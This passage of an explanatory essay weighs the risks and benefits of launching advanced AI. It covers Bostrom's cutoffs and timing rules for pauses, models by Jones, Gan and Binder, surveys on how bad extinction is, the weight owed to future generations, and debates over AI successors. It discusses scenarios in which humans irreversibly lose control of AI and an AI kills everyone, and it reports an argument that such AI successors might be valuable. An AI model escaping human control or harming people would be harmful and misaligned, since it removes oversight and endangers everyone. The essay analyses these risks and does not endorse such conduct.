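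The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, commenting on Bostrom's paper, objected that a count of life-years omits things people care about. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences but thought that some of them cancel out, since concern for children favours a later launch and concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He added that AI might make the world easier to understand, and that most people already use devices they don't understand. He left the wish for humanity to survive to a separate analysis.

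That last omission matters most. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström points out that the balance between children and parents covers only people who are already alive. Häggström also cares about later generations, and this is a preference of someone alive today, even though those generations do not exist yet. A calculation that counts only the people alive today can therefore still leave out much of what they want.

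Häggström also guesses that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. This is not survey evidence, and some people might refuse only because they doubt they would live that long. But if they believed the offer and still refused, the formula would imply that the extra centuries added at most about 1 percent to the value of their lives. It seems more likely that they would be refusing in order to protect something other than their own years of life.

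Some outcomes might also be worse than death. Another LessWrong reader worried that powerful people could use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure always meant a life as bad as the average remaining life is good, the cutoff with 3 percent discounting would fall from 44 percent to 28 percent. Bostrom suggests that an AI with the wrong goals might instead leave many people alive. The tolerable chance of building such an AI would then be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

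Bostrom does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct, and suggests that it could be one part of a more complicated moral outlook. Häggström calls this caveat a "deniability clause". He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and postpone the one that includes future generations, especially if policymakers use the first as a guide.

### Whose consent counts

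Kulveit objected that Bostrom's analysis puts a utilitarian planner in the place of a surgical patient, who can refuse the operation. Bostrom answered that working out the risks and benefits can inform a decision without settling who should make it. The actual decision will probably come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so Bostrom thinks it is useful to know which decision different people have reason to push for.

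This answers the objection that the model gives power to a planner, but it doesn't establish what would make a launch legitimate. Häggström argues for informed consent. Requiring it from everyone on Earth would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

A majority vote would still differ from a patient's consent, because the people who voted no would face the same risk as everyone else. A refusal would also bind people who wanted to go ahead. One defender of Bostrom's paper compared a government ban to holding a gun to a surgeon's head while a patient dies. An 85-year-old with heart disease might reasonably accept a risk that a healthy parent of young children would reject, but neither could choose only for themselves.

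## How the answer changes when risk can be reduced first

The cutoffs so far come from comparing launching AI immediately with never launching it. Most proposals for caution would have developers wait while researchers make AI safer, and launch it later. A 50 percent risk of extinction today would be far below the 97 percent cutoff for a life of 1,400 years, so launching now would be better than never launching. But if ten years of research could bring the risk below 20 percent, launching now might still be a bad mistake.

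In the surgery analogy, whether to wait for a better surgeon depends on how quickly surgeons are improving and how likely the patient is to die in the meantime.

### The timing rule

Bostrom's timing model keeps the two mortality rates, m₀ without AI and m₁ with it, and adds a risk that falls over time. If the risk starts at p₀ and safety research lowers it at a continuous rate r, the risk of launching after t years is:

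P(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt)

A person alive today can then expect this many more years of life:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t)) / m₁

The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance that the person is still alive at the launch by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1/m₁ years that would follow.

To find the best launch date, compare what a person gains and loses from one more year of waiting. The person gains an ordinary year of life, and the risk falls by r × P, which is worth r × P / m₁ years. But the person also has a chance m₀ of dying during the year and missing a launch worth (1 − P) / m₁ years. The gains and losses are equal when:

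1 + r × P / m₁ = m₀ × (1 − P) / m₁

Solving for P gives the risk at which to launch:

threshold = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Above the threshold it is better to wait, and below it, better to launch.

Suppose the risk falls by 10 percent a year, which makes r about 0.105. With Bostrom's mortality rates of 2.5 percent and 0.07 percent, the threshold is about 19 percent. A risk that starts at 50 percent takes 9.4 years to fall that far. In the model, about 21 percent of people now alive would die during the wait, but the rest would face a 19 percent risk instead of a 50 percent one. Launching immediately would give the average person 700 more years, and waiting about 910.

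If safety research achieves nothing, r is zero and the formula gives the old 97 percent cutoff again. The two are related in a simple way:

threshold = cutoff × m₀ / (m₀ + r)

When risk falls 10 percent a year, the fraction on the right is 0.19, so the threshold is about a fifth of the launch-or-never cutoff. If AI would add only 20 years to life, the cutoff is 33 percent but the threshold is about 6 percent. Because the cutoff can't exceed 100 percent, no benefit from AI could justify launching at a risk above about 19 percent while risk is still falling at that rate.

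The same reasoning applies to Jones's 25 percent cutoff for halved mortality. In Jones's model, mortality and discounting together reduce the value of the future by 2 percent a year, and this rate replaces m₀. If the risk fell by 10 percent a year, the planner should wait until the risk reached about 4 percent.

The next table shows how the answer varies with the speed of safety progress. The waiting times are Bostrom's, and the thresholds are calculated from the formula.

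| Yearly fall in risk | Threshold | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast progress in safety favour an early launch, because waiting either reduces the risk very little or reduces it enough within a short time. But a planner who launches early because progress is slow accepts a large risk, while one who launches after two years of fast progress accepts a risk of about 1 percent.

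Discounting at 3 percent a year lengthens the 9.4-year wait to 11.3 years, because the distant years that AI would add count for less. If life after AI is also twice as good, the wait drops to 6.7 years, since people who discount the future want the better life sooner. Adding Bostrom's medium curvature over lifespan raises it to 8.4 years. Discounting matters much more when risk falls slowly. If risk starts at 50 percent and falls 1 percent a year, the 3 percent discount rate changes the advice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

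### The death rate while waiting

Bostrom's constant mortality rate of 2.5 percent places too many deaths in the early years. This did not affect the undiscounted cutoff, but it does affect the timing rule, which depends on how many people will die during the next year of waiting.

Today's 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76 percent of humanity. Setting m₀ to 0.76 percent and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold from 19 percent to about 6 percent. The 6 percent figure is not in Bostrom's paper, but it follows from the same comparison of one year's gains and losses. A risk that started at 50 percent and fell 10 percent a year would take about 20 years to reach 6 percent.

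Twenty years is somewhat too long, because the threshold would rise during the wait. The calculation counts only people alive today, and a larger share of them will die each year as they age. If that share reached 1 percent after 17 years, the threshold would be about 8 percent, and the risk would have fallen to about the same level. The best wait would then be 17 years, nearly twice Bostrom's 9.4. The share will probably reach 2.5 percent only after several decades, when most of these people are old.

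Under this rule, the threshold also varies widely between individuals. US actuarial tables for 2019 give a 25-year-old man about a 4.3 percent chance of dying before 45, or roughly 0.2 percent a year. At that mortality rate, with catastrophe risk falling 10 percent a year, the threshold is about 1.4 percent. For an elderly person with a 10 percent chance of dying each year, it is 48 percent. These two people might agree that AI should eventually be launched but disagree by decades about when.

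Even the 6 percent figure may be too high, because the model assigns 1,400 years to everyone alive at the launch. Most people who die in a given year are old, but the model counts each of their deaths as the same loss as a child's. If AI cured diseases without reversing ageing, an 85-year-old who just missed the cures might lose only a few years. Delay would then cause a much smaller loss than the number of deaths suggests.

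### Lives lost to delay

People who oppose a pause in AI development often point to the number of people who would die during it. The world has tens of thousands of leading medical researchers, and advanced AI might do the work of hundreds of millions. Cures that would otherwise have taken until 2200 could then arrive within years. If AI would have saved nearly everyone who dies in the meantime, each year of delay results in about 62 million deaths that could have been prevented.

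This leads to the rule of thumb that a one-year pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by about one percentage point. One percent of the world's population is about 82 million people, which is more than die each year, so the rule is a little stricter than the present death rate requires. It is also close to the timing rule. At the 6 percent threshold, if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, another year of waiting lowers it by about 0.6 percentage points, while about 0.76 percent of people die. With Bostrom's higher mortality rate, the pause would have to lower the risk by nearly 2 points.

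Suppose the risk of extinction is 2 percent and a ten-year pause would halve it. At 68 million deaths a year, which allows for an ageing population, about 680 million people, or around 8 percent of humanity, would die during the pause. The risk would fall by one percentage point. If only the lives of people alive today count, the pause does more harm than good.

The usual reply is that both numbers in this example favour the opponents of a pause. A five-year pause, timed for when safety researchers could make the most of it, might also halve the risk, and about 4 percent of people would die during it. If the starting risk were 20 percent, the pause would remove 10 percentage points and be clearly worthwhile. It would break even at a starting risk of about 8 percent, which is within the range of 5 to 10 percent that AI researchers typically gave in the AI Impacts survey. So two people who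 agree that a pause would halve the risk, and agree about whose lives count, could still reach opposite conclusions if one puts the risk at 3 percent and the other at 15 percent.

A pause might also cause fewer deaths than the rule assumes. If it covered only the most dangerous systems, developers could keep improving narrower medical tools. But narrow tools aren't always safe, since an AI that was very good at designing viral genomes would be dangerous even if it could do little else. Some people who argue forcefully that delay causes deaths still favour going slower, because they think the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe is too high.

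### When only extinction counts

Bostrom cites an earlier timing model, published by Damon Binder in 2021, in which individual deaths carry no weight. Binder's planner wants only to maximise the chance that humanity survives. Waiting is costly because nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or some other disaster might destroy humanity before superintelligence arrives to help prevent it. If μ is the yearly risk of extinction from these other causes, the planner should launch once the risk from AI falls to:

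threshold = μ / (μ + r)

With other extinction risks at 0.1 percent a year and AI risk falling by 10 percent a year, the threshold in Binder's model is just under 1 percent. The person-affecting calculation gave 6 percent with the same rate of safety progress. The difference comes almost entirely from what is lost by waiting a year, which is a 0.1 percent chance of losing everyone in Binder's model and the near-certain loss of 0.76 percent of people in the person-affecting calculation.

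Binder also points out that a government or company may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If a government thought it had a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, and superintelligence would protect it, it would launch once the risk of catastrophe fell below about 9 percent. Better safety methods could then have the perverse effect of making the government launch sooner. If a new method lowered the risk from 12 percent to 7 percent, the government would launch right away, although Binder's planner would want to wait until the risk was below 1 percent.

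### A short pause at the end

Bostrom expects safety progress to speed up and then slow down, rather than continue at the steady rate used in the timing rule. Until developers have a system capable enough to launch as superintelligence, researchers can study only weaker models and develop general theories. Once they have that system, they can test it in confined conditions, look for ways it might fail and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore assumes very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and then several years at roughly the pace before the system existed. After that, only slow, fundamental research remains.

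Under the timing rule, this pattern favours a short pause because the threshold is low while risk is falling quickly, which makes waiting worthwhile, and jumps when progress slows. Suppose a new system carries a 50 percent risk, and six months of work at a rate of 90 percent a year reduces it to 16 percent. If progress then slowed to 1 percent a year, the threshold would be 69 percent with Bostrom's mortality rate and 39 percent with today's death rate. Launching would be better in either case, because the remaining risk is below both thresholds.

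The choice of death rate matters when progress slows less sharply. If the risk in this example continued to fall by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's rate would favour launching at once, because the 16 percent risk is below the 19 percent threshold, while today's death rate would favour waiting several more years, because its threshold is 6 percent. Bostrom's multiphase results use the higher death rate and assume that life after AI will be twice as good, both of which shorten the best pause.

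Bostrom works through eight scenarios with different rates of progress and different times until capable systems exist. In many of them, the best pause once those systems exist lasts between a few months and a few years. If the decision-maker can also speed up the earlier stage, it is often best to do so, because the period when safety work is most productive then starts sooner. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, AI that would otherwise have been ready in five years launches after 1.3 years.

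Hurrying through the early stage relies on the later pause taking place. If developers rush to build a capable system and competition then forces them to launch it without pausing, they lose safety research at both stages. Bostrom recognises that a leading company can pause only until its rivals catch up, and he thinks any current lead is a few months. A company acting alone could therefore take only the shortest of the recommended pauses.

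Governments could impose a longer pause, but Bostrom lists many ways this could go wrong. Work might move to military programmes or to less careful countries. Computer chips and better algorithms might accumulate during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended. A temporary ban might become permanent. Bostrom's waiting times do not account for these risks, so they apply to a pause that works as intended.

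The planner may not know how dangerous the system is, so Bostrom also models safety tests. At the start of the pause, the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing equals the current risk. Systems with 10 and 20 percent risks pass 90 and 80 percent of the time, so a test result does little to distinguish them. The tests are much better at identifying a system with a 95 percent risk. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it fails. This does better than choosing a launch date in advance, provided that decision-makers will act on a failed test.

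Progress in ordinary medicine would also reduce the risk of dying while waiting. Bostrom imagines learning that, even without superintelligence, age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. A 50-year wait would then carry less risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. The paper calculates how a fall in mortality would change the best pause, but does not estimate how likely such a fall is. That probability matters a good deal, especially if AI that is too weak to threaten humanity can still do much of the medical research.

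### How much safety a year might buy

The results of these models depend on r, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses one set of guesses to model an AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, building stronger AI models and doing safety research. The model covers the period from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months in the model, with a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI.

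Under one of Gan's policies, the company spends the first year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so building stronger models at the original pace takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the company uses the rest for more safety research. The chance of losing control falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes in the central case. In the central case, it falls to 2 percent. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service.

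At today's death rate, about 0.76 percent of people would die during a one-year delay, which is tiny compared with a fall of 67 percentage points in the risk of losing control of AI. But people might survive under an AI they could no longer control. Even if only one loss of control in 20 led to extinction, the policy would still reduce the risk of extinction by more than 3 percentage points, over four times the share of people who would die during the delay.

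That comparison depends on numbers that Gan describes as "judgments, not estimates". They come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group's example assumes that a system of risk limits and outside assessors would cut the chance of losing control from 75 to about 40 percent, and Gan sets the productivity of safety research to reproduce that fall. The model can therefore show what would follow if slowing down worked about as well as the group expects, but it provides no evidence that slowing down would work that well.

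Slowing down could increase the danger. Gan separates the risk of running a powerful AI model from the risk of moving to a stronger one. A slower company takes the same steps but runs each dangerous model for longer. In one version of Gan's analysis, where safety research achieves nothing, limiting the computing power for building stronger models raises the chance of losing control by 5.4 percentage points.

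Gan's results also give only limited support for delaying the pause. If safety research is equally productive throughout, the best time for a 12-month pause is at the start of the 18-month period. If research productivity triples as models improve, and half of what researchers learn early on stops being useful, the best pause begins after about nine months. However, it lowers the risk by only 3 percentage points more than an immediate pause, which is a small gain given the chance that the later pause never happens.

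### Paying to reduce the risk

Pausing looks less attractive when it delays only economic growth. Tom Houlden's extension of Jones's first model adds a six-month pause that lowers AI's yearly extinction risk by 5 or 10 percent. In his model, AI raises growth to 30 percent a year and brings no medical benefits. The pause raises the value of the future by about 3 percent in the best case, but in most cases the lost growth outweighs the extra safety. Houlden's original results suggested that pausing was rarely worthwhile even when the planner could choose the length of the pause. In August 2025, he reported that a coding error had affected these latter results. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses in cases where the original found none.

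Spending on safety can also reduce the risk without delaying the launch. In the 2025 paper on existential risk, Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much a country should spend on making it safer. The risk arrives once, after ten years of spending. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 percent and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

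Jones values the remaining life of an average American at about 120 years of consumption by the time the risk arrives. Removing half a percentage point of risk is therefore worth about 60 percent of one year's GDP. Given how effective the spending is in the model, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk were only 0.5 percent, the best amount would still be 8.3 percent of GDP.

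To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times, varying the initial risk from zero to 2 percent and the other main inputs over wide ranges. In 65 percent of the runs, it was best to spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year (about $850 per American) on reducing the risk. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. The 65 percent figure depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not the probability that such spending is justified. But the range for the initial risk is low compared with AI researchers' estimates, and raising its upper limit to 10 percent increases the figure to 86.5 percent.

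None of these results gives weight to future generations. The value people place on their own lives is enough to justify the spending, and it increases if AI will let them live longer. The medical benefits that raise the launch-or-never cutoff therefore also raise the amount worth spending to make the launch safe.

Effective spending would also shorten the wait. In Bostrom's model, if the risk started at 50 percent and spending increased its yearly fall from 10 percent to 50 percent, the best wait would drop from 9.4 years to 3.9. The risk at launch would be 3.4 percent instead of 19 percent.

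## Whether a death from AI and a death from disease count the same

The cutoffs and the timing rule both assume that a 1 percent chance of AI killing everyone counts the same as the certain death of 1 percent of humanity from disease. Jones takes the individual's point of view, from which the chance of dying is 1 percent either way, but concedes that many people would not treat the two as equal.

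With 8.2 billion people alive, a disease that killed 10 percent of them would cause 820 million deaths. A 10 percent chance of extinction would cause the same number on average, but it would probably kill nobody. Some people might prefer the gamble for that reason, or because everyone would share the same fate. A reason to prefer the disease is that more than 7 billion people would survive to raise children and continue what the dead had begun.

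### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the largest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because survivors could rebuild and humanity might have a very long future. In a paper on population ethics, Rendall quotes an estimate that the war with no survivors would be "something like a million times worse".

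Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction on about 2,300 people in Britain and the United States. They lowered the death toll in his second outcome from 99 percent to 80 percent to make recovery more believable. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked "no catastrophe" best and extinction worst then said which step was worse, the one from no deaths to 80 percent or the one from 80 percent to 100 percent. The table gives the share who chose the second step in each of five versions of the question.

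| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and survival would lead to a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about most people's first reaction. The zebra and sterility versions suggest that people react this way because they think mainly about the victims, although the American result for sterility was not statistically significant. Among people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, 86 percent chose the second step without prompting, but only 28 people answered that version.

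The 77 percent figure measures what people conclude if they accept that the future will be long and wonderful, not whether they expect such a future. That version also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which may have swayed some of them.

Even people who gave the majority answer to the plain question could think extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. Suppose the deaths of everyone alive would be a loss of 100. Killing 80 percent of people is then a loss of 80, and killing the rest adds 20 plus whatever else extinction destroys. The second step is worse than the first only if that extra loss is more than 60, so someone who judged the first step worse could still think extinction is up to 60 percent worse than the deaths alone. The experiment also compared outcomes that were certain to happen, so it does not directly test how people would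 choose between a 10 percent chance of extinction and the certain death of 10 percent of people.

Later surveys suggest that most people think extinction would be bad but don't give it overwhelming weight. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that between 66 and 70 percent of their American and Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be bad, and 7 to 9 percent thought it would be good. The strongest reasons for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. Yet Americans ranked reducing the risk sixth out of eight social priorities, with health care first. The median American said extinction would need to be 30 percent likely this century for reducing the risk to become the top priority, and the median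 Chinese participant said 40 percent.

These answers are hard to reconcile with extinction being a million times worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone. Hopelessness does not explain them, since 92 percent of Americans in one of the surveys thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk, and participants in another rated governments as most able to do so. But the required likelihood can depend on what people consider first. In one experiment, the median was 9.5 percent among people who had just thought about a threat to a city of a million and 20 percent among the rest, although both groups gave preventing extinction about the same priority relative to other social issues. Such surveys show that many people reject Jones's exchange rate, but not what rate should replace it.

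### Future people as part of the loss

Much of the disagreement comes down to how much weight to give people who are not yet born. Take the earlier example, in which AI would increase the average living person's remaining years from 40 to 80. Let F be the value of all future generations, measured in years of life per person now alive. Without AI, the future is worth 40 + F. With successful AI it is worth 80 + F, and extinction is worth nothing. The cutoff becomes:

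cutoff = 1 − (40 + F) / (80 + F) = 40 / (80 + F)

If the population stays at its present size, F is roughly the number of years humanity would last after everyone now living has died. A longer future can give the same F if future lives count for less than present ones. An F of 400 could mean 400 more years in which future lives count fully, or 40,000 years in which each counts for 1 percent of a present life.

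| F, in years per living person | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 24 | 38% |
| 400 | 8% |
| 4,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.004% |

Someone who thinks extinction is 60 percent worse than the deaths alone would choose a value of 24, which is 60 percent of 40. So the majority answer in the survey is compatible with any cutoff from 38 to 50 percent. A person who gives future generations even modest weight, and expects humanity to last a few thousand years, would accept far less risk.

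Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) extends this reasoning to space settlement. If each star in our local supercluster of galaxies could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling it would forgo more than 10 trillion potential lives. Because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades would still lose only a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction would lose all of it. If the future could last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom concluded that for a standard utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

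The same paper reached a different conclusion for someone who counts only people who exist or will exist anyway. On that view, extinction would cut about 40 years from each life, a disaster on the scale of poverty, hunger and disease. Bostrom wrote that someone who holds this view would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people now alive would die of old age before technology could save them. The 2026 models calculate that balance in detail, so the two papers differ partly because Bostrom chose to analyse a different moral view.

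Many people object that the standard utilitarian view gives the interests of the 8 billion people now alive almost no weight, just because far more people might exist one day. This objection is serious when F is in the billions but weak when F is 400, because people now alive still account for about a sixth of all the value in the future with successful AI.

Giving future people no weight also has odd results. It would allow a society to accept a 1 percent risk of extinction every year if faster medical progress saved just over 1 percent of the people then alive. That society would have a 63 percent chance of going extinct within a century. Defenders of the trade reply that it would not be repeated, because successful AI would end most disease and leave no comparable benefit to justify taking the risk again.

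Children who will be born before any catastrophe are an intermediate group. If an AI launched in 2035 killed everyone, it would kill nine-year-olds who did not exist in 2025. A planner in 2025 who counted only people then alive would leave those children out, which few people would defend. Including them requires some concern for people who don't exist yet, but not for their possible descendants.

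### Why "now or never" matters so much

Jones found that giving more weight to the distant future can raise the acceptable risk to more than 90 percent if AI halves mortality. In the formula above, a larger F lowers the cutoff instead. The results differ because future generations in Jones's model also live longer, but only if the planner accepts AI now.

Suppose AI doubles the lifespans of future people as well. The future is then worth 40 + F without AI and 80 + 2F with it. The second total is twice the first however large F is, so the cutoff returns to 50 percent. Although extinction would destroy an enormous future, rejecting AI would halve that future's value.

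But rejecting AI this decade probably wouldn't leave every later generation with short lives. Ordinary research might eventually produce the same medicine, or people might build a safer AI later. The next table assumes that if the medicine arrives in either of these ways, it comes too late for anyone now alive but in time for all future generations.

| Chance that the medicine arrives later anyway | Cutoff if F is 400 | Cutoff if F is 4,000 |
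|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 27% | 25% |
| 90% | 9% | 5% |
| 100% | 5% | 0.5% |

If the medicine is certain to arrive later, the cutoff is even lower than in the case where AI does nothing for future people. Extinction would then destroy future people's longer lives, and those extra years no longer count as a benefit of going ahead today.

Jones's result falls in the same way. In that calculation, the future is worth about 180 discounted years without AI and 2,000 with it. If AI could halve mortality safely after a 50-year delay, waiting would be worth about 1,560 discounted years, and the cutoff from the health gain would drop from 91 percent to about 22 percent. With a ten-year delay, the cutoff would be about 5 percent, or 8 percent if the later AI still carried a 3 percent risk of extinction.

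Even 5 percent is a high risk to accept to avoid a ten-year delay. The figure comes from the model's fixed birth rate, which means that ten years of higher mortality leave the population about 5 percent smaller forever. Jones's steady-state model instead fixes the number of births each year, so the delay causes only a limited loss, while the future is endless. In that model, a planner who does not discount the future would accept almost no extinction risk to avoid the delay, compared with up to 50 percent if the choice were now or never.

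Jones recognises this limit, noting in the 2023 paper that it may be best to delay AI while safety work can still lower the risk, and that the cutoffs apply once the risk can fall no further. A planner who cares about the distant future would accept a 90 percent risk if that condition is met, but hardly any if it isn't.

### How extinction risk affects patience

*The Paradox of Doom* asks whether a person should react differently to the risk of dying alone and the risk of dying with everyone else. It opens by noting that everyone dies eventually but "we had better not all die on the same day". In its simple model, each person has a yearly chance m of dying individually, humanity has a yearly chance M of going extinct, and people discount the future only because of these risks.

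For a completely selfish person, the discount rate is about m + M, where m is the individual death rate and M is the extinction rate. The two risks are interchangeable, as Jones's "same units" claim requires. For someone who cares about descendants as much as about themselves, births offset individual deaths, and the rate becomes about m + M − b, where b is the birth rate. If the population is constant, m and b cancel, leaving only M, because no children can replace the dead after extinction.

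*The Paradox of Doom* also considers a parent who values children only insofar as they carry the parent's genes. Because a child carries about half of them, births offset only part of the risk of individual death. For this parent, the risk of dying from disease matters, but less than an equal risk of extinction.

In the constant-population case, births fall whenever people live longer, so even if AI halved mortality, the total number of years lived would not increase. A planner who only added up those years would see no gain. Most people would still think it better for one person to live to 90 than for two people to live to 45, which suggests that the total leaves out something important about a long life.

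The paradox in the title is that people who learn extinction is more likely have reason to discount the future more, which makes them less willing to invest in anything with distant benefits, including preventing extinction. With a constant population and a 1 percent yearly risk, humanity can expect to last 100 years, and cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point adds 11 years. If the yearly risk is 5 percent, humanity can expect to last 20 years, and the same cut adds only about five months.

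Other threats to humanity could raise the tolerable risk from AI, because a future already in danger is worth less. If nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats together posed a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction, humanity could expect about 1,000 more years. F would then be about 960, and the cutoff in the 40-and-80-year example would be about 4 percent. At a 1 percent yearly risk, F would be only about 60 and the cutoff about 29 percent. These figures assume that AI would not reduce the other threats. If it did, the cutoff would be higher.

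The paradox is weaker for the risk from AI itself. *The Paradox of Doom* assumes a danger that returns every year, whereas the cutoff models assume a single danger at launch. A one-time risk of 10 percent reduces the weight of every later year by 10 percent, but the reduction does not compound. The paper also makes an exception for people who believe a particular measure will lower the risk, since success would make them more patient again. Supporters of delaying AI for safety research presumably believe this about delay. The paper does not model the decision to spend on prevention, so its claim that greater danger weakens the incentive to act is a plausible inference from the discount rates, not a full result.

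### AI as humanity's successor

The calculations with F assume that nothing of value would follow human extinction. That would be true if an asteroid destroyed all complex life, but an AI that killed everyone might build its own civilisation. Some advocates of faster development argue that a utilitarian who gives equal weight to all conscious beings has no obvious reason to prefer a human future to an AI one. They accept that killing everyone alive would be terrible, but think the further loss of future generations may be much smaller than *Astronomical Waste* implies. They also think the case for delay often depends on a special concern for the human species.

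They also point out that every generation dies and is replaced by new people. If people can accept being replaced by their great-grandchildren, they may have less reason than they think to reject being replaced by AI.

This argument can be added to the formula. If S is the value of the successors' civilisation in the same units as F, the cutoff becomes:

cutoff = 40 / (80 + F − S)

With F at 400 and no valuable successors, the cutoff is 8 percent. If successors would be exactly as valuable as future humans, the cutoff returns to 50 percent, the figure for people alive today. If they would be 10 percent more valuable, it reaches 100 percent, so the planner would launch an AI that was certain to kill everyone. Many people will take that result as evidence that the reasoning is flawed.

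Critics answer that AI systems may not be conscious, in which case a civilisation of them might contain no welfare. Advocates reply that many leading theories of consciousness allow for conscious machines, and that few people who favour delay have argued in detail that AI would lack experiences. Critics also doubt that AI would care about the things that make life good, whereas human children inherit many of their parents' values through shared genes and culture. Advocates reply that AI systems learn from human writing and might inherit some of those values too.

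An AI that killed its creators would also be a poor example of what AI could become. A society that took its time might create digital beings with good lives and decent aims without anyone dying. Some AI disasters would also leave no successors. If someone used an AI to design a deadly virus, as in one of Jones's two scenarios, the machines might stop once the people who maintained them were dead.

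Another answer appeals to existing people's preferences. Most people want humanity to continue, and AI systems that nobody has built have no wishes to weigh against theirs. A couple who choose to have a baby instead of buying a robot do not wrong the robot. Advocates respond that people save little for distant generations, so the wish for humanity to continue may be weak. But one family's savings have almost no effect on whether humanity survives, so the amount people save is weak evidence of how much they care.

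The disagreement about AI's moral worth may remain unsettled for a long time. This uncertainty favours delay, because people who wait can still create AI successors later, whereas extinction can't be reversed. Advocates disagree, saying that delay could also keep a better civilisation from arising. Under the formula, the mere possibility of valuable successors makes little difference. If there is a 10 percent chance that they would be as valuable as future humans, and otherwise they would have no value, the cutoff rises only from 8 to 9 percent. At even odds it is 14 percent. It returns to 50 percent only if valuable successors are nearly certain, and nobody has evidence for that.

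### Causing a death and delaying a cure

People killed by AI would die because someone built it, whereas people who die of cancer during a pause in AI development would die of a disease that already exists. Many moral views treat causing a death as worse than failing to prevent one, but the cutoff formula gives both the same weight.

Opponents of a pause argue that if a government stops researchers from finding a cure and a patient dies as a result, the government has harmed the patient, not merely failed to help. They distinguish this from a researcher choosing other work, because the government uses force to stop people who want to go ahead. The earlier comparison with holding a gun to a surgeon's head makes the same point.

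Their critics reply that a cancer patient might well sue a factory whose chemicals caused the cancer, but would not sue a scientist who retired a year before discovering a cure, or an agency that turned down the scientist's grant. People have a claim against those who poison them, but generally no claim to the results of research that nobody has done yet. On this view, disease kills the patients who die because a pause delays a cure, though supporters of the pause still need to justify the lives lost.

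Whether someone uses force does not determine who is harmed or wronged. A surgeon who walks out during an operation uses no force but clearly harms the patient, because the surgeon has taken on a duty to finish. A government that forces a scientist to retire wrongs the scientist, but most people would not say that it wrongs everyone the scientist's later discoveries might have saved.

The surgeon comparison also leaves out the reason for a pause, which is the risk to other people. An ordinary operation endangers only the patient. If a new procedure might kill everyone in the hospital, stopping the surgeon would protect the other patients, even if the person on the table died. Drug regulators make a similar but less extreme choice when they withhold a treatment until trials show it is safe, knowing that some patients may die in the meantime.

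A planner who accepts the distinction can give years of life that AI destroys more weight than years that it fails to add. If AI would add G years to the average life when it succeeds and take away L years when it fails, and each lost year counts k times as much as a gained one, the cutoff is:

cutoff = G / (G + k × L)

When k is 1, this is the original formula. The next table shows how other weights change the cutoff for someone with 40 years left.

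| Years AI would add | Equal weight | Lost years count double | Lost years count tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 40 | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 1,360 | 97% | 94% | 77% |

Whether a death from AI counts as worse than a death from disease matters most if AI brings modest medical progress, and much less if AI ends ageing. The gain from ending ageing is so large that even if a death from AI counts as ten times worse, the highest tolerable risk of catastrophe is still 77 percent. Someone who thinks no benefit could justify such a risk must therefore hold a stronger view, such as that nobody may risk other people's lives without their consent.

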